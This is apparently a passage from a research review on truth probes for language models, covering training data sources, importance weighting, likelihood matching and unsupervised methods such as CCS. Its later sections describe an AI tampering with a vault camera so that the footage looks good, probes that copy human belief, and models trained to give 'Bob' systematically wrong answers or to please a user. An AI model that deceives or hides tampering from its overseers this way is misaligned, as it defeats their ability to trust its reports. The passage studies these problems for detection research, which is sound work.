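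They compared two training sets. The "model-specific" set had the same form as the test set, with answers chosen by the probed model. The "generic" set paired each question with its reference answer and with a plausible wrong answer written by Mistral. Both sets used the same misleading opening, and they trained a linear classifier on the last token of the answer. In all three models tested, the classifier trained on the generic set was less accurate on the model's own mistakes.

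One possible explanation is that a probe trained on invented wrong answers learns to reject unlikely answers. Each wrong answer in the test set is the one the model preferred under greedy decoding, so such a probe would tend to accept it. Which model wrote the answers is a less convincing explanation, because one of the three probed models was a version of Mistral, and the generic set was worse for that model too.

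Part of the gap between the two training sets may reflect a shortcut, so the result doesn't show that the model-specific probe was better at detecting truth. Simhi and colleagues also trained a probe on the last token of the question, before the model had answered, and found that it could predict which known questions the model would get wrong. A model-specific probe can therefore use some property of the question, such as how easily the misleading examples cause the model to answer it wrongly. Such properties don't help a probe trained on the generic set, where every question has one right and one wrong answer.

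Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) mention a similar finding in a footnote in *HACK*, without numbers: a probe trained on data that was not specific to the model was worse at detecting the model's own errors. Their main results also support using model-specific data. Among questions that two models both knew, the sets that each model got wrong had an overlap of only 0.09 to 0.16, where 0 means no shared questions and 1 means identical sets. A generic dataset gives every model the same wrong answers, so it can't reflect these differences.

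Changing the prompt also changed which questions a single model got wrong, with an overlap of 0.29 to 0.47 between prompts. But a probe trained on errors from some prompts and tested on errors from another lost less than 5 points of accuracy compared with a probe trained on the test prompt. So a probe can still work when the set of wrongly answered questions changes a lot, at least when all the answers are the model's own.

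### Answers that another model wrote

The results so far seem to favor training on a model's own answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), however, probes worked almost as well on text that other models had written. The researchers asked five chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters for long, detailed replies on subjects such as biographies, court cases and scientific topics. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation in the replies and marked it as supported or unsupported.

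Obeso and colleagues trained a detector for each of five models on that model's own replies, then tested each detector on replies from all five. A detector's AUROC on another model's replies was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's replies. They also trained a detector for Mistral Small 24B on replies from Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a detector trained on Mistral's own replies, even though all of its training examples were teacher-forced.

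Detectors built on larger models did better on text from every model, and all the detectors did better on text from smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model writes true things that a smaller model has never learned and so can't recognise as true. This is a reason to think that the detectors rely on what the model reading the text has learned, whichever model wrote it.

The probes may rely on familiarity more than on truth. Most of the errors are invented names, dates or citations, and an entity is labelled unsupported if the search found too little information about it. A detector that flagged entities missing from the reading model's training data would do well on all five models' replies. It would have more trouble with a false statement about two real, well-known things, and Obeso and colleagues say their method isn't designed for such errors.

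The detectors in this comparison combined a linear classifier with LoRA adapters, which are small trained additions to the language model's weights that change the hidden states the classifier reads, so they were not strictly probes. The researchers also tested plain linear probes, but not across models. The web-search labels are noisy too. In a check on passages with planted errors, the labeling procedure found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Such noise tends to shrink the differences between detectors, so the true drop from changing the author may be somewhat larger than 0.02 to 0.04.

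CH-Wang and colleagues got a similar result without adapters. They ran responses written by Llama 2 13B through the 7B and 70B versions as forced text, and trained probes on those models' hidden states. They found no statistically significant difference in how well the probes detected errors. All three models come from the same family, so the 13B model's text was probably close to what the other two would have written.

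### Author, likelihood and kind of error

These findings conflict only if all teacher-forced answers differ from model-chosen ones in the same way. A model produces the same hidden states for the same text, so who wrote an answer matters only because it changes the text, particularly its probability under the model and the kinds of errors it contains.

A biography written by Llama and given to Mistral is teacher-forced but natural, because Mistral might have written a similar one with similar invented dates. A source that calls Elvis Presley obscure is both forced and unusual, and so is an atomic number picked at random. Edited text like this can give a probe a cue that is missing from the model's own mistakes.

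Servedio and colleagues come closest to changing likelihood alone, because they made plausible versions of the swapped-fact statements. They trained classifiers on either the random or the plausible swaps and tested them all on the plausible ones. At the best layer of Llama 2 7B, accuracy was 74.5% after training on random swaps and 76.9% after training on plausible ones. At the best layer of OPT-6.7b, it was 64.8% with random swaps and 64.0% with plausible ones. The plausible training sets were only about a quarter as large, which may have hidden some of their advantage, but training on implausible falsehoods evidently did little harm to accuracy here.

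Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes for Llama 3.1 8B on either the model's short trivia answers or its long replies, so the same model wrote both formats. On short answers, the probes trained on long replies scored less than 0.05 AUROC below those trained on short answers. On long replies, the probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 below those trained on long replies, and extra training examples did not close the gap. This gap was larger than the one from switching to another model's text.

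| What changed between training and test | Comparison | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the author | Obeso and colleagues, replies by other models | 0.02–0.04 AUROC |
| Mostly the likelihood of false statements | Servedio and colleagues, random or plausible swaps | 0–2 points of accuracy |
| Which questions the model gets wrong | Simhi and colleagues, different prompts | under 5 points of accuracy |
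| Length and kind of error | Obeso and colleagues, short answers to long replies | about 0.10 AUROC |
| Author, likelihood and kind of error | CH-Wang and colleagues, edited to sampled errors | 0.09–0.19 F1 |

The measures differ, so the losses are only roughly comparable. They suggest that the kind of error and the format of the answer matter more than who wrote it. The effect of an answer's likelihood is less clear. It caused little loss with short statements, but it is a plausible reason why the generic answers failed in Simhi and colleagues' test, where the model preferred the wrong answer.

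In a cleaner experiment, the researcher would collect wrong answers to the same questions from the probed model, another model, and an editor, and match them for likelihood and format before training. If the edited answers still made worse training data, the kind of error would be the likely reason.

### Whether hidden states mark text as foreign

A model could also represent a whole passage as something it would not have written. Who wrote the text would then matter, but only through the evidence that accumulates over the passage. G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for such an effect in *From Simulation to Enaction* by measuring entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on a few next tokens and high when it spreads that probability over many.

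The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct read replies to the same 20 prompts from itself and four other chat models. Its entropy was lowest on its own replies, whether they appeared as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn or without any chat format. Llama's replies might have been more predictable for all five models, so the researchers repeated the test with every pairing of the models. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own text.

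The base version of Llama, which had no chat training, showed no such gap. Among chat models, the gap was close to zero at about 2 billion parameters and grew to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. (A nat is a unit of entropy, and an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of about 0.7 nats.) In OLMo 3 32B, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training, the gap first appeared after fine-tuning on example conversations, and only in the assistant's turn. Later stages extended it to other formats.

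This can't explain the failed transfers in the experiments by CH-Wang and colleagues or Servedio and colleagues, because their models had no chat training. But even base models track surprise, meaning how unlikely the latest token was given the model's own predictions. G. and Lindsey found that a base model's entropy fell as unsurprising tokens built up in the text. A forced answer made of unlikely words could change a base model's hidden states even if the model doesn't recognize its own writing.

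The chat model's hidden states also differed depending on who wrote the text. The researchers had the model read conversations in which the assistant's turns were either its own or replacements written by Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct. For each kind of text, they grouped the hidden states at one layer by surprise or entropy and averaged each group. The averages traced a curve as surprise or entropy rose, but the curves for own and replaced text lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The replacements came from a much smaller model, so they probably differed in quality and content as well as in how well they matched the chat model's predictions.

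When asked, chat models can also report whether someone else wrote the beginning of their reply. According to G. and Lindsey, this uses a separate mechanism that is active only immediately before the model answers that question. A probe that reads the last token of an ordinary answer would therefore be unlikely to detect this mechanism, so the implicit signal is the greater concern.

What that signal does to a truth probe depends on how it is related to the labels. Suppose that foreign text adds the same vector δ to the hidden state of every answer. A probe trained on forced answers, with weights w and constant b, would give an own answer with hidden state h the score

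w·h + b

and the same answer, if it were foreign, the score

w·(h + δ) + b = (w·h + b) + w·δ

The probe's scores for all forced answers shift by the same amount, w·δ. The order of the answers within each kind doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC for that kind. But a cutoff chosen on forced answers will be wrong for the model's own. This kind of shift would produce results like the statement classifier's on OPT's sentences, where the AUROC was respectable but the cutoff was in the wrong place. The researcher could correct the cutoff with a small set of labeled answers from the model.

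The shift is more harmful if it differs between true and false answers. The true answer to a known question is often what the model would have written, so only the false one differs from the model's own output. Putting a large weight on δ will then lower the probe's training loss. The model's own answers lack that component whether they are true or false, so the probe will tend to classify the false ones as true. Moving the cutoff will not restore the lost ranking of true answers above false ones.

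Chat models may make this problem worse because what they will say is often decided before they begin. G. and Lindsey gave them open-ended prompts and found that the topic was largely fixed before the first token. Entropy rose when the researchers started the reply on a different topic. It might also rise when "Sydney" is forced on a model that was about to answer "Canberra". On questions the model would answer correctly, a mismatch between the forced answer and the planned one would be an excellent sign that the forced answer is false, but this sign would be missing whenever the model had planned to say "Sydney". Nobody has yet tested whether truth probes use such a signal.

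In the worst case, the truth direction would rotate when the text is foreign, as the directions for surprise and entropy seem to. A probe trained on forced answers would then fail even to rank the model's own answers correctly. Obeso and colleagues measured only small losses between models, which is evidence against a large rotation, but their adapters could have learned to compensate for one. Repeating their comparison with linear probes on unmodified chat models, including the 70-billion-parameter ones where the foreign-text effect is strongest, would settle whether the truth direction rotates.

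## Weighting and selecting answers by the model's probability

Researchers can make forced answers resemble the model's own answers by weighting each one in training by its probability under the model. This is a form of importance weighting, a standard way to learn about one distribution using examples from another. Full weighting brings back the familiarity problem of the model's own answers, and on some questions it puts almost all the weight on a single candidate. Researchers can also select answers so that true and false ones have equal probability under the model, or keep only questions the model can answer correctly.

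### How weighting turns forced answers into own answers

Suppose the candidate answers to question q come from a distribution r(a|q), such as an equal chance for every answer on a list. Give each candidate the importance weight

v(q, a) = P(a|q) / r(a|q)

and let L(q, a) be the probe's loss on that question and answer. The expected weighted loss for the question is

Σₐ r(a|q) × [P(a|q) / r(a|q)] × L(q, a) = Σₐ P(a|q) × L(q, a)

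The right-hand side is the expected loss on answers sampled from the model at temperature 1. The distribution r cancels, so the result no longer depends on where the candidates came from.

Kimura and Hino (2024) give the general form of this result in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. The result requires that an example's label not depend on which distribution the example came from, which is true here because "Canberra" is correct regardless of its source. The candidates must also include every answer the model might give. If the list has only a reference answer and a fabricated one, the weights reproduce only the model's preference between those two.

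For answers sampled from the model at temperature 1, r equals P, so every weight is 1. Multiplying by P(a|q) would count the probability twice. But removing duplicate samples discards the information about how often each answer came up, and weighting the remaining answers by P(a|q) approximately restores it.

Very large weights make training unstable, so Kimura and Hino also describe Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 version, which raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the candidates count equally, as in ordinary forced training, and at λ = 1 they count in proportion to how often the model would give them. If every answer in the list has the same chance of being picked, the weights are proportional to P(a|q)^λ. Sampling whole answers at temperature 1/λ would give the same proportions, but ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time, so it matches them only roughly.

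The earlier example of 100 questions, 60 of them known, shows how the familiarity problem returns. Suppose each question has one correct and one wrong candidate, and the correct one has 95% of their combined probability on known questions and 10% on unknown ones. If each question has the same total weight, a rule that calls an answer true whenever the question is known gets these shares of the weight right:

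| λ | Share the familiarity rule gets right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 79% |
| 1 | 93% |

At λ = 1, the rule does as well as it did on the model's greedy answers. A small λ weakens this shortcut but keeps the training data close to the original forced answers, where likelihood may predict the label.

### One wrong answer with nearly all the weight

Gekhman and colleagues give the example of asking Gemma 2 9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

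| Answer | Label | P(a\|q) | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | wrong | 0.761 | 0.873 |
| Volvo | correct | 0.012 | 0.110 |
| BMW Group | wrong | 0.001 | 0.114 |
| Stellantis | wrong | near 0 | 0.041 |
| BMW engines | wrong | near 0 | 0.036 |
| Volvo Buses | correct | near 0 | 0.001 |

The model never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples. Weighting the six candidates by P(a|q) gives "BMW" 0.761/0.774, or about 98% of the total weight.

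The effective sample size measures how concentrated the weights are:

(Σv)² / Σv²

The effective sample size equals the number of candidates when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single candidate has all the weight. Here it is 0.774² / (0.761² + 0.012² + 0.001²), or about 1.03. The six candidates therefore contribute little more than one greedy answer would.

If every question had the same total weight, 2,000 questions like this one would still have an effective sample size of about 2,000, so the whole training set isn't necessarily too small. But the probe would lack comparisons between right and wrong answers to the same question.

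In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) warn that the formula is a loose approximation that depends only on the weights. It doesn't account for how similar the examples are. If "BMW" and "BMW Group" shared the weight equally, the effective sample size would be 2, even though the two answers are wrong in nearly the same way.

The researcher can spread the weight more evenly in several ways. The table treats probabilities near zero as exactly zero, so its effective sample size for the square root is slightly too low.

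| Weight | Share on "BMW" | Share on correct answers | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(a\|q) | 98% | 2% | 1.03 |
| P(a\|q), capped at 0.1 | 88% | 11% | 1.26 |
| Square root of P(a\|q) | 86% | 11% | 1.33 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 74% | 9% | 1.75 |
| P(a\|q), capped at 0.012 | 48% | 48% | 2.16 |
| Equal weights | 17% | 33% | 6 |

Capping, also called clipping, lowers the largest weights but leaves the small ones unchanged. The correct answers count as much as "BMW" only if the cap is as low as the probability of "Volvo". An answer with a probability of 2% then counts as much as one with 90%, so the weights carry little information about what the model would write.

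Kimura and Hino describe a smoother limit, the relative weight P/((1 − λ)r + λP), which cannot exceed 1/λ. With six equally likely candidates and λ = 0.5, "BMW" still has 92% of the weight.

The square root corresponds to λ = 0.5, or a temperature of 2. Length normalisation also raises each probability to a power, but the power is 1/n for an answer of length n, so it favours longer answers. In the example, "BMW Group" is about a twelfth as likely as "Volvo" but gets slightly more weight. The normalised scores add up to 1.175, so they aren't probabilities, and weighting by them doesn't reproduce the model's own answers at any temperature.

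### When weights change a linear probe

A probe trained on weighted forced answers can differ from one trained on the model's own answers, even when the expected losses are equal. With a limited training set, the effect of the weights depends on whether a linear probe can classify every example correctly.

If it can't, it has to make some mistakes, and the weights help determine which ones. If it can, the data are linearly separable and no such compromise is necessary. Let s be the length of the probe's weight vector w, and let m be an example's margin, meaning its distance from the probe's decision boundary on the correct side. When s × m is large, the example's logistic loss is about e^(−sm). Multiplying the loss by an importance weight v gives

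v × e^(−sm) = e^(−s(m − (ln v)/s))

so the weight has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by (ln v)/s. On separable data, a longer w always reduces the loss once its direction is right, so s keeps growing during training and this shift shrinks towards zero. For instance, "BMW" has about 63 times the weight of "Volvo", and the natural logarithm of 63 is about 4. This difference is worth a full unit of margin when s is 4, but only a tenth of a unit when s is 40.

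In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained neural networks to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but their effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. The effect also faded in a logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, trained on separable points in two dimensions.

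An L2 penalty discourages large values in w and so stops s from growing without limit. Adding one restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, did not.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained the result in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. They proved that a linear classifier on separable data approaches the direction with the largest minimum margin, whatever the weights are. Its difference from that direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t after t training steps, so the weights can still matter in a run of ordinary length. When the data aren't separable, the weights permanently affect the solution.

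In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain why the weights stop mattering. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and copying points doesn't move the widest gap between two groups of points. They trace the problem to how quickly the logistic loss falls as the margin grows. If the loss falls as a power of the margin instead of exponentially, the weights keep their influence.

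Truth probes often have separable training data. Llama-3-8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so a linear probe can almost always fit any labels for 4,096 examples. But researchers usually regularize their probes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* uses weight decay, which limits the growth of w, and stops training after 1,000 steps, while *Masked by Consensus* uses an L2 penalty. Importance weights should therefore affect these probes, by an amount that depends on the strength of the penalty. Byrd and Lipton point out that this dependence is awkward, because the penalty's strength has no obvious connection to the distribution the researcher wants to imitate.

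The weights always affect a difference-of-means probe because they directly enter the two averages. In the Volvo example, "BMW" would get almost all the weight in the average for false answers.

One can also draw a new training set from the candidates in proportion to P(a|q). Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class changed their networks' predictions, even though weighting that class did not. Resampling would almost certainly leave out "Volvo Buses", whereas weighting keeps it in the training set, where a probe that fits the data perfectly must classify it correctly however small its weight is.

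### The closest experiments

No published study appears to have trained a truth probe on candidate answers weighted by P(a|q). Several recent studies use weights or likelihood for other purposes. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) uses weights because most of its training answers are correct, and *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses them because hallucinated tokens are rare.

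To reduce noise, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the model's likelihood to mask high-loss cases in training. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) weights tokens instead of training examples, giving surprising tokens more weight when it averages the hidden states in a reasoning step. This raised a probe's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.854 to 0.864.

The closest experiment is in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026). Their probe predicts from the prompt alone how often the model will answer wrongly. For each question, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and used the share of wrong answers as the label.

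This is what probability weighting reduces to when a probe can't see the answer. If e is the probability of a wrong answer and p is the probe's estimate of e, then

Σₐ P(a|q) × L(q, a) = −[e log p + (1 − e) log(1 − p)]

which is the logistic loss with e as the label. In tests on five models, these labels usually worked better than labels from a single greedy answer. On SQuAD, the gain in AUROC ranged from 0.005 to 0.048. There was no consistent gain for probes that read the answer's hidden states, which makes sense because the truth of one answer doesn't depend on what else the model might have said.

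Miftakhova and Zaytsev also tried weighting each sampled answer by its length-normalised likelihood. The average AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.778 on SQuAD and from 0.741 to 0.740 on Natural Questions. They explain that the samples already reflect the model's probabilities, so the extra weight biases the estimate towards likely answers. This is evidence against weighting the model's own samples, but it doesn't show how well weighting would work on forced answers.

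### Matching true and false answers on likelihood

Probability weighting makes the training answers more like the model's own, but likelihood can still predict the label. Researchers can prevent this by matching the answers so that the true ones are no more likely than the false ones. Servedio and colleagues did something close to this by choosing plausible false statements.

Researchers can also match true and false answers by likelihood using a different kind of weighting. They sort the answers into bands by likelihood, then give the true answers in each band the same total weight as the false ones. In a band with 90 true answers and 10 false ones, each false answer counts nine times as much as a true one. If a band contains only true or only false answers, no weights can balance it, so researchers have to drop it.

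Correct and wrong answers to the same question are hardest to match by probability when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.9, no wrong answer can have more than 0.1. Matching within questions therefore favours questions where the model gives correct and wrong answers similar probabilities, which are the ones where it is least clear that the model has stored the answer.

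The researcher could instead match a confident wrong answer to one question with a confident right answer to another. But this no longer compares right and wrong answers to the same question, and confident mistakes may come from unusual questions, such as the one about the B58.

von Klinski and colleagues avoid the limit by changing the prompt. The questions whose system prompt demands the wrong answer make up a third of their new probe's training data, and the rest is divided equally between plain and negated statements. The true answer is usually the likelier one only in the plain statements, so the mix weakens the link between likelihood and truth across the dataset without matching the two answers in each pair.

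The tests of older probes suggest that pairing true and false answers to the same prompt isn't enough. One probe was trained on about 130,000 responses, with a truthful and a dishonest reply to each prompt. Its training set was the largest of any probe tested, but its AUROC was only 0.64 when the false answers were more likely than the true ones.

### Training on known questions only

Gekhman and colleagues deal with familiarity by excluding questions the model seems not to know. They use EntityQuestions, a dataset built from facts in Wikidata, and take questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They then build a training set for each model in three steps:

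1. They generate a greedy answer to each question and keep the question only if that answer exactly matches the reference. The greedy answer becomes the true example.
2. They take the false example at random from the incorrect answers among 200 samples at temperature 2, and drop the question if there are none.
3. They draw 500 questions of each type, for a total of 2,000 questions and 4,000 answers.

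They use about 200 development questions to choose the layer. Training on only half as many questions gave nearly the same performance.

All the examples belong to the left-hand column of the four-cell table, and every question appears once with each label, so the model's familiarity with a question can't predict the label. But the second step removes some of the facts the model knows best, because it drops any question that the model answers correctly in all 200 samples.

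Weighting these examples by P(a|q) would undo the balance between labels. If the correct answer had a probability of 0.9 and the incorrect one 0.001, the true example would have 99.9% of the weight for that question.

In this training set, the answer labeled true still tends to be more likely than the one labeled false. The true answer is the greedy one, so it has the more likely token at the first position where the two answers differ. If each answer is a single token, the true one must be at least as likely as the false one. Later tokens can reverse the order in longer answers, but this is probably uncommon.

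Sampling at temperature 2 can make the gap very large, because it takes the square root of every token's probability and then rescales. For example, if one token has a probability of 0.9 and a thousand others have 0.0001 each, the first token's chance falls to about 9% at temperature 2, and the other 91% is spread across the thousand unlikely tokens. For questions about spouses, the grader is also instructed to mark a response incorrect if it doesn't name a person, so nonsense can become a false example.

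The sampled errors may therefore have a milder form of the likelihood problem that affects fabricated answers. Labeling the more likely answer in each training pair as true would probably be correct almost every time.

Probes may also predict the model's own choice more easily than the correct answer. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model chose. The second was more accurate, often above 90%. In the known-question recipe, the model always chose the correct answer, so the labels for correctness and for the model's choice are the same.

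*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses the same ambiguity in probes trained only where a model answers truthfully. Its probes still tracked the truth in middle layers, but their predictions were inverted in later layers, so the choice of layer can matter a great deal.

The development questions that Gekhman and colleagues used to choose a layer may have helped here, because they include some that the model answers incorrectly. Their final probe also ranks answers better than likelihood does, so it can't be detecting likelihood alone.

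A simple improvement is to use the most likely incorrect answer among the 200 samples instead of a random one. The researcher could also report how well likelihood alone separates the training examples. To break the link between likelihood and correctness more thoroughly, the researcher could add questions that the model can answer correctly but gets wrong under Simhi and colleagues' misleading prompts.

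## Finding knowledge the model does not state

Every probe described so far is trained on questions whose correct answers people already know. Those answers are easy to find when the questions are about bus manufacturers or spouses. But a probe would be most valuable on questions that only the model can answer, and people can't label those.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond. It predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and picks a sequence whose footage looks good to people. Some of these sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the AI has to represent the tampering somewhere, even though the footage doesn't show it.

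The developers could train an extra output, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on scenes simple enough for people to label, but at least two kinds of reporter would fit those labels. A "direct translator" reports what the AI's internal state implies about the diamond, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so they have the same training loss. Only the direct translator would report tampering that people can't see. If people mislabel some of the scenes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

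*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a theorem. It proves that training with feedback based only on an AI's behaviour can't guarantee an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct, because an AI that gives the answers people would judge to be true can do just as well in training.

A truth probe is a very simple reporter. The theorem doesn't directly cover it, because a probe reads hidden states and not just behaviour. But if truth and human belief agree on every training example, the labels fit both equally well, so training could produce a probe for either. Simplicity may help, since a linear probe can't itself compute what a person would believe. It could still find that belief in the hidden states if the model has already computed it, which would probably help the model predict human writing during training.

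### What each source of answers can reveal

Suppose a model has stored the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital but answers "Sydney" because the user seems to expect it. Greedy decoding produces only "Sydney". A good probe will give that answer a low score, which warns the user but doesn't supply the right answer. The low score also doesn't show that the model had stored the right answer, since a wrong guess about a person it has no information on could score just as low.

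Sampling answers to a question about Australia's capital might produce "Canberra", but sampling is least likely to help when the model rarely gives the right answer. With forced answers, a researcher can place "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" after the question and compare their scores. This can reveal a correct answer that the model never writes, as long as the researcher's list includes it. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, the list is always complete because there are only two possible answers.

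The probe doesn't have to be trained on the same kind of answers it later scores. One trained on a model's own answers can score forced candidates, although it may not rank them well if it learned only to recognise questions the model knows the answer to. Either way, people have to supply the training labels. They can label only the questions they can check and hope the probe works on harder ones, or look for a training method that needs no labels.

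### Training a probe without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed such a method, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They force both "Yes" and "No" after each question, so that one of the two texts must be true. If p⁺ is the probe's output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "No" text, CCS minimises the average over questions of

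(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term is small only when the output for one of the texts is near zero. With outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 for both, it is 0.25.

A probe could also reach zero loss by scoring every text that ends in "Yes" as 1 and every text that ends in "No" as 0. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average hidden state of the "Yes" texts from the hidden state of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts.

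A probe that detects only whether the subject is familiar to the model can't bring the loss close to zero. It gives both texts the same score p, so its loss is (2p − 1)² + p², which is never below 0.2. It is harder to rule out a probe that detects likelihood. If a model answers only "Yes" or "No", its probabilities for the two add up to 1, and when it strongly favours one of them, both terms of the loss are close to zero. A probe that read these probabilities from the hidden states would have a low loss even when the model's favoured answer was false.

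Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models. Choosing the answer to which the model gave the higher probability, after correcting for any general preference for one of the two, gave 67.2%. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%, which is 12.5 points higher than CCS, which uses no labels.

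CCS also doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used labels to decide this in their evaluation, choosing whichever reading was more accurate on the test data. They suggest that logical relations between statements could determine it without labels.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested whether CCS could find knowledge that a model doesn't state by starting prompts with questions that had been answered wrongly. These examples had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. If CCS had read only the model's output probabilities, its accuracy should have fallen too, so this is good evidence that it found something else, though only in one model.

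### Other features that satisfy the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish knowledge from other binary features. If h is any binary feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss, because the outputs add up to 1 and one of them is 0. The theorem doesn't establish that a linear probe could compute h from the hidden states or that training would find it, so they also ran experiments.

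One experiment tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on film reviews, with "positive" and "negative" as the two forced answers and either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". Two other unsupervised methods mostly did the same.

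In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, also assigned at random. The unsupervised probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have been detecting whether the forced answer repeated the word Alice used.

That explanation does not apply to another experiment, in which the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt showed Alice deliberately answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. She gave no opinion on the text being tested. Almost half of the CCS probes still predicted the wrong answer she would have given on texts about companies, while doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. The other unsupervised methods were less affected.

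A probe can detect Alice's opinion instead of the model's knowledge, just as it could detect the human simulator's answer in the vault example. A person's beliefs are usually consistent too, so requiring a probe's outputs to follow more rules of logic wouldn't distinguish those beliefs from the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same problem.

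Logistic regression trained with correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the model's hidden states still contained the right answer. The unsupervised methods had found a more prominent feature instead. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS removes the most salient difference between the two texts, the wording of the answer, and assumes that the next most salient difference reflects knowledge. Training with labels avoids this assumption, but people can supply correct labels only for questions they can answer.

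### Models trained to give Bob wrong answers

People can label only some questions, so it matters whether a probe trained where the model is truthful still works where it isn't. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name was "Bob". For addition, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls "12 + 34 = 56" true. The experiment covered 12 tasks and eight base models.

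The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the model gives the correct answer, so a probe could learn to detect either the truth or the model's answer. On Bob's prompts, a probe that had learned to detect the truth would contradict the model instead of repeating Bob's mistakes.

To measure the results, Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth each probe recovered:

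(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's labels on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of one trained to predict the correct labels on Alice's prompts. Logistic regression on the hidden states of both forced answers together performed best, recovering 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it still recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

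Probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth on Bob's prompts, but those on later layers sometimes followed the model's answer instead. Scores on Alice's prompts wouldn't reveal this problem, so Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer that reached at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over guessing.

Unsupervised probes worked fairly well when they too were trained only on Alice's easy questions. CCS recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions. When the researchers trained it on all the prompts, including Bob's, this fell to 15%, even though CCS doesn't need labels and so should have benefited from the extra data. One likely reason is that Bob's wrong answers are also consistent, so mixing the two characters gave CCS another feature that fit its loss.

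These results show that a probe can distinguish truth from what the model is about to say, but they are weaker evidence that it can distinguish truth from what people believe. Alice's labels are all correct, including on many questions that Bob's rule would get wrong, so the training data already count against that rule. In Christiano and colleagues' vault scenario, no training example separates the truth from what people would conclude.

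The wrong answers are also somewhat artificial. For several tasks, the prompt asks whether Bob "thinks" a statement is true, so a model that has learned his habits gives the right answer to the question as written. Such a model would need to represent both the fact and Bob's opinion of it, and might well keep them more separate than a model that had made a mistake.

### Why probes and outputs disagree

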